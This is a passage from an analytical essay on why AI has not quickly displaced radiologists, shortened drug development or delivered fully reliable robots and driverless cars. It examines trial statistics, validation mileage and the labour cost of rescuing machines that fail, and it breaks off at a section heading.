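In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Cross's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* reports that the world was still short of radiologists in 2020. Ten years have now passed, and Hinton has said that he was speaking only about reading images and was wrong about the timing.

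Hospitals have continued to hire radiologists even though many AI products for radiology are available. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the United Kingdom had 29% fewer consultant radiologists in 2024 than it needed. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

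One explanation is that most of these products are narrow. A program may look for a single problem, such as a bleed in the brain, while a radiologist reading the same scan has to notice a tumour or a fracture as well. A hospital could buy dozens of programs and still need someone to look for the problems they don't cover.

Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, take tissue samples and discuss difficult cases with other doctors. Suppose reading images takes half their time and software cuts that half by 44%. Their total work then falls by 22%. If the number of patients grows by 5% a year, their workload returns to its original level in about five years.

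Demand for breast screening is growing. Recent guidelines extend it to women in their forties and early seventies, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that this will add to the workload. Many programmes are already short of staff, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to maintain double reading. Understaffed programmes can use the time that software saves to clear their backlogs without dismissing anyone.

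Liability and payment rules probably slow replacement too. If a radiologist misses a cancer, it is fairly clear who is responsible, but if software missed it while reading the scan alone, the patient might blame the developer, the hospital or both. American insurers generally pay for a doctor's reading, so a hospital that removed the doctor could lose the fee.

Regulators have already let software work alone on a narrow task, so these obstacles can sometimes be overcome. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients with healthy eyes, with no specialist checking its results. The Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. This suggests that the bigger barriers to replacing radiologists are that each product does only a narrow task and that radiologists also do other work.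 Rising demand helps explain why partial automation hasn't reduced their employment.

More capable general models could weaken the first of these barriers, but a model's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it helps doctors. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could use it scored 76%, and doctors who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might help doctors more.

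Following Hinton's advice would have been harmful even if he had been wrong by only a few years, because an American doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out around 2021, and programmes restarted then would have produced none until about 2026.

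## AI-designed cancer drugs and the length of clinical trials

AI can help chemists design a cancer drug in months, but testing the drug in patients still takes years. Most of the money also goes to these trials, and most drugs fail in them. AI has so far done little to change that.

### From target to approval

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, such as the overactive enzyme that imatinib blocks. Chemists look for molecules that bind to the target, then alter the best ones to make them stronger, safer and easier for the body to absorb. After animal tests, the company asks regulators for permission to try the drug in people. Researchers mainly look for a safe dose in Phase I, for the first evidence that the drug works in Phase II, and for confirmation in a large group in Phase III.

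In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published widely used estimates for each step in *How to improve R&D productivity*:

| Step | Typical time (years) | Cost per attempt ($ million) | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that bind to the target | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Select the most promising | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Improve them | 2 | 10 | 85% |
| Test in animals | 1 | 5 | 69% |
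| Phase I | 1.5 | 15 | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 40 | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 150 | 70% |
| Regulators' review | 1.5 | 40 | 91% |

The steps of developing a drug add up to 13.5 years, 5.5 of them before human trials. The cost estimates are out of date, but drugs still fail in much the same pattern. An industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that about 8% of all drugs entering Phase I, and about 5% of cancer drugs, were eventually approved. Phase II had the lowest success rate, at 29%.

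Phase II is hard because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps people. Until then, the evidence comes mostly from experiments on cells and mice, which are often misleading.

Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, puts the cost of developing a drug at up to $2.6 billion. This is far more than the table's costs for one drug because it includes spending on drugs that failed and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

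### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in the folded protein. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's sister company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. The network learned to turn these clues into a three-dimensional shape by training on structures scientists had already worked out. Scientists had solved roughly 170,000 structures in sixty years, according to The Business Times' *AI for life science*, and within two years AlphaFold had predicted more than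 200 million.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to design drugs with this technology, has since built IsoDDE. This system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists choose which molecules to make and test, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains.

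In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs said that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach, 2026) gives the scores on the hardest cases as 50% for IsoDDE and 23% for AlphaFold 3. That would be a large improvement, although IsoDDE still got half of those cases wrong. The Pharma Letter notes that these are the company's own results and that nobody has independently replicated them.

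### What it doesn't predict

To become a drug, a molecule that binds to a target must also reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and avoid acting on other proteins. Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D* that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

Above all, AlphaFold and IsoDDE don't predict whether blocking the target will help the patient. BRAF drugs, for example, work much better against melanoma than against bowel cancer. They block the same mutated protein in both diseases, so a model of how the drug fits that protein would make the same prediction for both. The results differ because the rest of the cell reacts differently. In most advanced tumours, the cells also differ from one another.

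Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, says that the industry is getting good at designing drugs, but often for the wrong targets. According to Shaywitz, Koller found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Better design software makes it easier to add more drugs for these targets, but gives little help in finding other targets that matter.

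Shaywitz argues that protein folding suited AI unusually well because decades of reliable experimental results were available to learn from. Evolution has also preserved the way proteins fold, so data from bacteria can help with human proteins. Evidence about what helps patients is much scarcer. Researchers can test a prediction about binding in the laboratory fairly quickly, but to test a prediction about survival they may have to wait years for a trial to finish. The Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt said that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

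### How much time faster discovery saves

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, five of them before human trials. If AI halves those five years, it saves 2.5 years, or about a fifth of the total. Even if AI eliminated those five years, patients would still wait seven years for the drug.

The Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine says AI shortens the time before Phase I from between 2.5 and 4.5 years to between 12 and 18 months, according to S&P Global. That is a reduction of one to 3.5 years. The company is comparing its own projects with an industry norm, so easier projects could explain part of the difference. However, *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) also accepts that AI has made early discovery considerably faster.

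Across the industry, development times grew in 2025 to match their longest of the past decade, according to *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). The time from idea to approval can grow even as discovery gets faster, because human trials and regulatory review take up more than half of it.

### How a higher success rate saves money

Paul and colleagues estimate that a drug company must start about 24 projects, and put eight or nine drugs into Phase I, for each drug that regulators approve. By their estimate, those projects, including the failures, cost about $870 million in total, excluding the cost of tying up the money for years.

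If the success rate in Phase II rose from 34% to 50%, the company would need to start only 16 or 17 projects for each approval. The cost per approval would fall by 22%, to about $680 million, although no trial would be shorter. Halving the cost of everything before human trials would save less, about $140 million or 16%.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), which Shaywitz co-wrote with a team led by Andreas Bender, also looks at which improvements would matter most. Shaywitz says their model showed the greatest benefit from raising clinical success rates, especially around Phase II. Much of the work on AI focuses instead on finding molecules, because good training data are available for that task.

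Santoro (2026) is right that most of the money spent on making a medicine goes on trials, but his claim that finding molecules was never the costly part is somewhat overstated. In Paul and colleagues' figures, the steps before human trials account for nearly a third of the cost, once failed projects are included.

### Isomorphic Labs: $7.7 billion before a first patient

In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, said Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, CNA reported.

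Investors still funded Isomorphic, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November, the two largest investments in any biotech company that year, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026). Including one in 2025, the three rounds total $7.7 billion.

Isomorphic has not announced giving a drug to a first patient. In its November funding statement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune diseases and said the money would help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials". The company then had about six weeks left to meet its revised deadline. The Pharma Letter had reported that several drugs were going through the studies that regulators require before a human trial, but the company hasn't publicly named any of them.

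A one-year delay is short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug, and is little evidence of whether the technology works. But trials and review typically take about eight years, so even if Isomorphic treats its first patient in the last days of 2026, an approval would come around the end of 2034.

Drug companies have been more careful with their money than Isomorphic's investors. Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront, with up to $1.7 billion more to follow, and Novartis paid $37.5 million, with up to $1.2 billion more. Each company committed only about 3% of the possible total and will pay most of the rest only if the drugs make progress. Such terms are normal in the industry, and they make the headline value of a deal poor evidence of what drug companies expect.

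Two days after the November funding round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a deal with the drug company MSD on a cancer target. Isomorphic will design the molecules, and MSD will handle the animal and human testing.

### Insilico's mesothelioma drug

Insilico is already testing a cancer drug, ISM6331, in patients. The drug blocks the TEAD proteins, which switch on genes that make cells grow. Insilico used generative AI to design the molecule, but other researchers had already identified TEAD as a target, and Vivace Therapeutics began testing a TEAD drug in patients before Insilico did.

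In October, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported Phase I results from 36 patients with advanced tumours. Many had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that asbestos often causes. At the highest dose, tumours shrank enough to count as a response in two of the five mesothelioma patients whom doctors could assess. Across all doses but the lowest, four of 22 assessable mesothelioma patients had responses. Three of those responses were continuing in mid-August, including one that had lasted about a year.

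Insilico put the 40% response rate at the highest dose in its headline, but that was two of five patients, far too few to establish a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Across all doses, four of 22 patients responded, which gives an interval of about 5% to 40%. The results also don't show that the highest dose works best. Two of the 17 patients on lower doses responded, and if the dose made no difference, at least two of the four responses would still fall in the highest-dose group about one time in five.

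The trial does give Insilico good reason to continue. Tumours seldom shrink this much without treatment, and these patients had typically had two earlier treatments. Blood levels of a substance that TEAD helps to control also fell, which suggests that the drug was reaching its target. Insilico reported no side effects severe enough to stop it from raising the dose. But even if none of the 36 patients had such a side effect, the true rate could be as high as about 8%.

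The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the drug helps patients live longer. Insilico also says the disease was under control in 68% of the 22 patients, but that figure includes people whose tumours stayed about the same size, which can happen for a while without an effective drug. The company plans to finish choosing a dose and then start a randomised Phase IIa trial, which will compare doses.

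### The lung fibrosis trial

The strongest evidence for a drug with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule comes from outside cancer. Insilico's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, the group on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

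This result is promising because patients with the disease normally get worse. But the 71 patients were in four groups of about 18, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. A Phase III trial began treating patients in September 2026. It will follow 320 people for 52 weeks each at 47 sites in China, and Insilico expects it to run until the end of 2029.

According to Singh, discovering rentosertib took about 18 months from choosing the target to selecting the molecule, compared with three or four years by older methods. The Phase III trial alone will take more than twice as long as the discovery did.

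### Do AI drugs pass Phase II more often?

PYMNTS reports that companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs through Phase II, compared with 29% for the industry, but adds that the clinical data are limited. The difference would be very important if it is real, because better predictions about patients would show up in Phase II.

The other published figures give less reason for confidence. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. A later analysis by the investment-data company PitchBook, reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, also found a 40% success rate in Phase II, compared with an industry average of 29%. PitchBook noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials.

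Four successes in ten trials would be unremarkable. If AI made no difference and each drug had a 29% chance of success, ten trials would still produce at least four successes about a third of the time. One more successful trial would raise the rate to five out of 11, or 45%. Researchers would need nearly 70 completed trials to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 45% from 29%. A conference study cited by IntuitionLabs found that 117 drugs developed with the help of AI had entered human trials, but only eight had completed Phase II.

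In an analysis for the data company IQVIA, Roland compared small companies' AI drugs with other drugs from companies of similar size, after checking that AI had really been involved. In Phase I, 75% of the AI drugs succeeded, a substantially higher rate than for the other drugs. In Phase II, the success rates did not clearly differ. The sample was small, but this is a fairer test than comparing AI companies with the whole industry.

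Higher success in Phase I probably means that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates. It could also reflect easier targets. Most of the AI programmes in Roland's analysis designed a new molecule for a known target, and a drug is more likely to succeed if earlier drugs have shown that its target is safe to block. The choice of target could also raise success rates in Phase II, even if the molecules were no better designed.

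PitchBook expects the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I to rise from about 8% to 18%. Success rates of 85% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, followed by ordinary rates for Phase III and review, would give almost exactly 18%. If only the Phase I advantage is real, the chance of approval is about 13%. Even that may be too high, because some of the extra drugs that pass Phase I may fail later.

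Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, has reason to promote AI drugs, but he told City News Service that they haven't shown a higher clinical success rate, since too few have completed late-stage trials.

### What counts as an AI drug

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Some of the first candidates failed. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, began them in January 2020, and its developers dropped it two years later. BenevolentAI's eczema cream missed its goals for itch and inflammation in 2023.

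The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI, because a successful drug that entered Phase I in 2020 would typically be approved only around 2028. The Business Times reasonably calls the lack of approvals "an artefact of timing". But the same delay means there are also few late-stage results to support the optimists.

The first approval may also settle less than people expect, because "AI drug" has no agreed meaning. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June 2026, and the company plans to submit it to the FDA. But according to IntuitionLabs, its designers used software that simulates the physics of binding, and they chose a target that other researchers had already validated. Whether zasocitinib counts as a late-stage success for AI depends on how strictly "AI drug" is defined.

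The most advanced example in cancer is a personalised melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck. Software picks out mutations in each patient's tumour, and the companies make a vaccine that trains the immune system to attack cells carrying them. Patients also receive Merck's existing checkpoint inhibitor, Keytruda. The companies announced that the combination met its goals for delaying the cancer's return in a Phase III trial (linked in Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). This could be an important advance for patients, but Primack and Rychlewski point out that the AI makes decisions about individual patients rather than discovering a drug for everyone.

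### Could the trials themselves get shorter?

Shaywitz writes that a trial's pace depends on the disease, since doctors have to treat patients and wait to see what happens. Computing can't shorten that wait, but the wait is only part of a trial. Each patient in the rentosertib trial will take the drug for 52 weeks, yet the trial should last more than three years. Finding 320 patients, an average of about seven per site, will presumably take much of the remaining time.

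Roland cites slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials as reasons development is taking longer. Software could help with both, for example by searching hospital records for eligible patients or drafting documents for regulators. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will be limited to easier jobs such as statistics and medical writing. He thinks the hard part is negotiating with hundreds of sites, enrolling patients and monitoring their data.

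More effective drugs would also shorten trials, because fewer patients are needed to detect a larger benefit. If an existing treatment shrinks tumours in 20% of patients and a new one does so in 30%, a trial needs about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new drug shrinks tumours in 40%, about 80 in each group are enough. At 20 new patients a month, recruitment would take eight months instead of 29. Imatinib worked so well that US regulators approved it less than three years after the first patient took it.

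A model might also make a smaller trial possible by identifying the patients a drug is most likely to help, since the benefit in the trial would then be larger. But doctors would have to test people to find those patients. If only one in four qualifies, recruiting 160 means testing 640, more than the 580 the larger trial would have needed. Fewer patients would take a drug that was unlikely to help them, but the trial might not finish any sooner.

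The French company Owkin hopes to improve the odds by training models on patient data from hospitals instead of starting with cells and mice. Its head of product, Jonas Béal, wants more than half of the drugs that enter trials to succeed, according to R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved*. At that rate, a company would need to start only two drugs in Phase I for each approval, instead of eight or nine. Béal acknowledges that the industry is nowhere near this.

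A biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, could save the most time if it showed within weeks whether a drug would help patients years later. Koller argues that a better understanding of disease could produce such biomarkers, and AI could help to find them. But to confirm that an early signal predicts survival, researchers must follow patients until they know who survived. Few of the cancer drugs approved on early signals such as tumour shrinkage have later been shown to extend survival.

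Shaywitz worked on biomarkers at Merck and recalls that his colleagues wanted a lot of evidence before they would stop a project because of one. Regulators ask for even more before they let a biomarker replace survival as the measure of a drug's benefit in a trial. Companies also have less reason to pay for validating a biomarker than for developing a new molecule, because rivals can use the biomarker too. Shaywitz suggests that disease charities, governments and groups of companies could share the cost.

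## What it costs to make a system robust, general and easy to use

A machine that works in a demonstration can still be years from being a product, just as a molecule that binds to its target is still years from being a drug. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described this gap to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He said that a truck was driving itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and that in about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars. He thought then that the technology was very close.

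The economist John Quiggin made the same mistake. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), he recalls that successful desert trials convinced him, but engineers had solved only the easiest part of the problem.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work after the demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and in his view "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thinks Tesla got through two or three during his five years there, with more to go. He says the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures do serious harm, and he includes software that guards private data as well as cars.

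Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years implies that failures fell by 60% to 75% a year. In 2018 Andrew Moore thought the industry needed to cut failures by more than 60% a year and was far from doing so. Either Tesla was improving much faster than the companies Moore had in mind, or the two men were counting different failures. We can't tell which from Karpathy's estimate, because he wasn't sure of it and didn't define a failure.

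His claim about equal work is even harder to check, because companies don't publish the amount of work they do alongside their failure rates. Elapsed time is a poor substitute, because a company that doubles its engineers, cars and computers every year may add nines at regular intervals even though each one takes far more work than the last.

Counting nines also misses the progress that engineers put into speed and generality instead of reliability. The winner of Amazon's 2015 picking contest picked 10 of its 12 items, or 83%. Ten years later, Amazon's stow robot was only slightly more reliable, succeeding in 85.9% of attempts, but it worked more than seven times as fast, on much fuller shelves and with a far wider range of products.

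Karpathy's claim is therefore best treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. Whether it should hold depends partly on how failures are divided between common and rare situations.

### Finding the failures

Engineers can't fix a failure until they have seen it or imagined it. Suppose a car meets many kinds of situation, and the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k². The second kind then occurs a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. Since the frequencies must add up to 1, the k-th is about 0.6/k².

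After n situations, the car has probably met the kinds that it would expect to meet at least once. Those are the kinds for which 0.6n/k² is at least 1, so they run up to about K = √(0.6n). Most of what it hasn't met lies beyond K, and the chance that the next situation is one of those kinds is about

0.6/(K+1)² + 0.6/(K+2)² + … ≈ 0.6/K ≈ 0.8/√n

After a self-driving car has met 100 situations, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about 8%. After 10,000 it is about 0.8%, so a hundredfold increase in experience cuts the chance only tenfold. If the car fails whenever it meets a new kind of situation, each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes a hundred times as many miles in total.

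By this rule, Waymo would need about 27 billion driverless miles to reach its next nine. It had driven 271.3 million by June 2026 and is adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would need well over a century to get there. If its total mileage doubled every year instead, it would need less than seven years, and each later nine would take just as long. Progress would then look steady from the outside, but the fleet would have to grow enormously to sustain it.

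Tesla's customers supply most of its miles at almost no cost to the company. They drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD in a year, about 35 times Waymo's driverless total. If the chance of meeting a new kind of situation falls with the square root of miles driven, and both companies learn equally well from each mile, Tesla's system would be about a sixth as likely as Waymo's to meet one. That advantage is much smaller than the 35-fold difference in mileage.

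Warehouse arms can collect experience much faster. Amazon's stow robots had made about 500,000 stows by early 2025. If the 36 robots planned for Spokane each worked 20 hours a day at the March rate, they would make a hundred times as many in about ten months.

The hundredfold rule depends on the unmeasured assumption that the frequency of rare kinds falls as 1/k². If it falls faster, as 1/k³, a tenfold cut takes about 32 times the exposure. If it falls more slowly, as 1/k^1.5, the same cut takes a thousand times the exposure.

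Karpathy's rule holds exactly in the simple case where the kinds of odd event are fixed in number and equally common. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten million miles, every further 23 million miles cuts the share of kinds still unseen to a tenth. Roads are unlikely to be like that, but a fenced warehouse floor comes closer because its owner can prevent most kinds of odd event.

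The rule fails most completely when a system can handle situations it has never met, as the drivers did when a light aircraft landed on their road in Washington State. A new model that could handle 90% of unseen kinds of situation would add a nine without any more driving. Patel suggested to Karpathy that developers now start with much of the common sense that driverless-car engineers spent years building, so later kinds of automation should go faster. Karpathy agreed that newer models generalise better but doubted that the benefit was so large, because the models still make mistakes and have many gaps.

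Google's RT-2 robot model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect in 2023. It failed 38% of its tests with unfamiliar objects and settings, compared with 68% for the model before it. That is a gain of about a quarter of a nine, where one nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Newer models may gain more.

Developers may also fail to fix a problem after their system encounters it. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes after the company had found both problems and updated the software. The hundredfold rule is too optimistic in those cases.

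### Proving that the failures have gone

Even if engineers had fixed everything, they would still need evidence of it. Suppose a car has a chance r of a fatal failure in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a car fails at an average rate of r times per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A car with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. After n miles without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

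In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers on American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years. Google then had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

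That was the easiest of their tests, since it assumed no failures at all. They also calculated the miles needed to measure a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, and to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet 20% safer than people really was safer:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
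| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if truly 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required mileage also rises as the human death rate falls. The American rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 (Truck News, *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025*, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). At 1.02, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to 294 million. Driverless Future had already calculated a similar figure, 291 million, by counting fatal crashes instead of deaths. Fatal crashes suit this formula better because one crash can kill several people.

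The biggest change since 2016 is the size of the fleets. By March 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months. But its total doesn't pass the test, which requires miles without a death, because Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. One death in the record would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two to about 580 million.

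If a fleet is far safer than human drivers, showing that it is safer takes far fewer miles than the 11 billion in the table. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimate, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 11 billion figure, since a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance, but it matters for larger improvements. An exact calculation gives an 87% chance of showing within 580 million miles that a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers is safer. At its present pace, Waymo will reach that total around the end of 2027.

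Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving couldn't settle the question of deaths before the cars went on sale, and that data on injuries and crashes would give an answer sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety needed only about 50 million Waymo miles to find 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Results for a single city are less certain because they rest on fewer miles. Clubic reports that the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had probably driven too little there by 2024 for that to mean much.

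The calculation also assumes that test driving resembles ordinary driving. Thomas (2016), replying to a colleague in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. Waymo's miles don't meet this requirement for the country as a whole because its comparison leaves out freeways and snow. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the comparison also can't adjust for every difference, such as the time of day.

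Strictly, the count should also restart with every software update, because the new version is a different system. Nobody does this, and it would be wasteful because most updates change little. Insurers use a compromise called credibility weighting, in which they rely more on a company's own record and less on a broader average as that record grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies the idea to driverless cars that move into new operating domains.

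Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, tests of specific scenarios and small pilot services, and letting regulators tighten or relax the rules as evidence came in. Adjusting the rules this way requires good data, but David Harkey, the Insurance Institute's president, said in 2026 that the present system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

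The same 3/n calculation applies outside driving. For the 36 patients in Insilico's cancer trial, it gives about 8%, and drug companies can't add patients as cheaply as Waymo adds miles. Amazon can measure even a 0.24% damage rate quickly, because 36 stow robots could make 100,000 attempts in less than a day.

### Paying for rescues

A company can put an unreliable machine to work if somebody rescues it when it fails. The labour this takes for each item is

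failure rate × time per rescue

Suppose a robot arm attempts to pick 1,000 items an hour, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. At a 99% success rate, the arm fails ten times an hour, and fixing those failures takes 20 minutes of labour. At 90%, it fails 100 times, which takes 200 minutes. A person who picks 300 items an hour by hand would also need 200 minutes to pick 1,000, so at 90% the arm saves no labour, and its owner still has to pay for it.

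The arm breaks even on labour when its failure rate equals the time to handle one item by hand divided by the time for one rescue. At 12 seconds per item and 120 seconds per rescue, that rate is 10%. Halving the rescue time saves as much labour as halving the failure rate, and may be easier.

Dealing with a robot's mistakes can quickly use up the time it saves, as Amazon's stow robot illustrates. In an hour it stows 224 items, which would take a person about 55 minutes. One person feeds three robots, so each robot uses 20 minutes of that person's time. It also drops about ten items. If someone needs two minutes to deal with each one, that takes another 20 minutes, and the robot saves only about 15. At 30 seconds a drop it would save 30 minutes, and at three and a half minutes it would save nothing. These handling times are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out jams and repairs.

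The robot's other common failure, in which it can't stow an item but keeps hold of it, is far less disruptive because nobody has to step in. A machine that detects its own mistakes and recovers from them can therefore be useful at a success rate that would otherwise be too low.

Call centres may be an even better place for an imperfect system. Karpathy expects AI to take about 80% of the routine work there and pass the other 20% to people, who would each supervise several AIs. If a passed call takes a person no longer than an ordinary one, and supervision takes little time, labour falls by nearly 80%. The arm in the first example saved no labour at 90% because rescuing an item took ten times as long as picking it. The call-centre saving also depends on the software passing on the right calls, because a wrong answer that a customer discovers a week later could take much longer to put right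 than the original call. Karpathy would wait a year or two before judging, because he thinks some companies may have to rehire people.

He is more sceptical about driverless taxis. He told Patel that their makers haven't removed the person but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. California's data suggest that he is right that people are still involved, but that they give little help. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars there stopped for remote help about once every 206 miles. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that is nearly 14 hours of driving. If each request took a minute, remote staff would spend about an eight-hundredth of the time that drivers would. At ten minutes a request, the share would still be little more than 1%.

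Averages understate the cost, however, because Waymo needs enough staff for its busiest moments, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Some rescues also require someone to move the car in person.

The cost of a rescue also depends on who can do it. Patel suggested that when a machine does 99% of a job, the people who do the last 1% may become more valuable, because the job can't be finished without them, and that their pay could rise until they are no longer needed. He said he was speculating. His idea is more plausible for people who are hard to replace, such as radiologists, who need years of training, than for warehouse workers, who can learn to pick up dropped parcels in a day. Karpathy thought radiology was a poor example because the job is so varied.

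Some failures can't be undone, such as a fatal crash or a cancer that spreads after a scan is wrongly marked clear. Where such failures are possible, people have to check the work before harm occurs, so they must check the successes as well as the failures. In the Swedish mammogram trial, a radiologist still read every scan, so the software could remove only the second reading.

### Opening a new site

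Generality affects a company's costs because the company must repeat some work in each new place. For Waymo, that work is mapping and supervised testing. El Español reports that Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, and that part of its recent funding will pay for mapping and deployment.

Companies seldom publish what it costs to open a new city. If it cost $10 million, spread over five years at Waymo's average of 16 rides a day per car, the cost per ride would depend heavily on the size of the fleet. It would be about 29 cents with San Francisco's 1,200 cars, but nearly $7 in a city with 50 cars. A service that needs much preparation in each city will therefore reach the big ones first and may never reach most small towns.

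Tesla's method should reduce this cost, because its cars don't need a detailed map. Karpathy, who helped build it, thinks it is the more scalable approach. But Tesla still has to show that its cars are safe enough without a driver in each new place. Nuro, for example, spent almost a year on supervised testing in Silicon Valley. Tesla's software will attempt almost any road while the owner supervises, but by mid-November 2026 it was carrying passengers without a supervising driver in only eight cities.

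Kiva's original robots were much easier to move, and the company said even a large installation took only weeks. Kiva could do this because it made every floor nearly the same, so most of the changes needed for a new site were made to the building.

A hospital can install software in an afternoon and still not know whether it works there, as Epic's sepsis tool showed. To find out, someone has to compare the tool's warnings with what happened to the hospital's own patients. If nobody does this work, doctors have to deal with the false alarms and patients are harmed by the missed cases.

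### Installing and maintaining it
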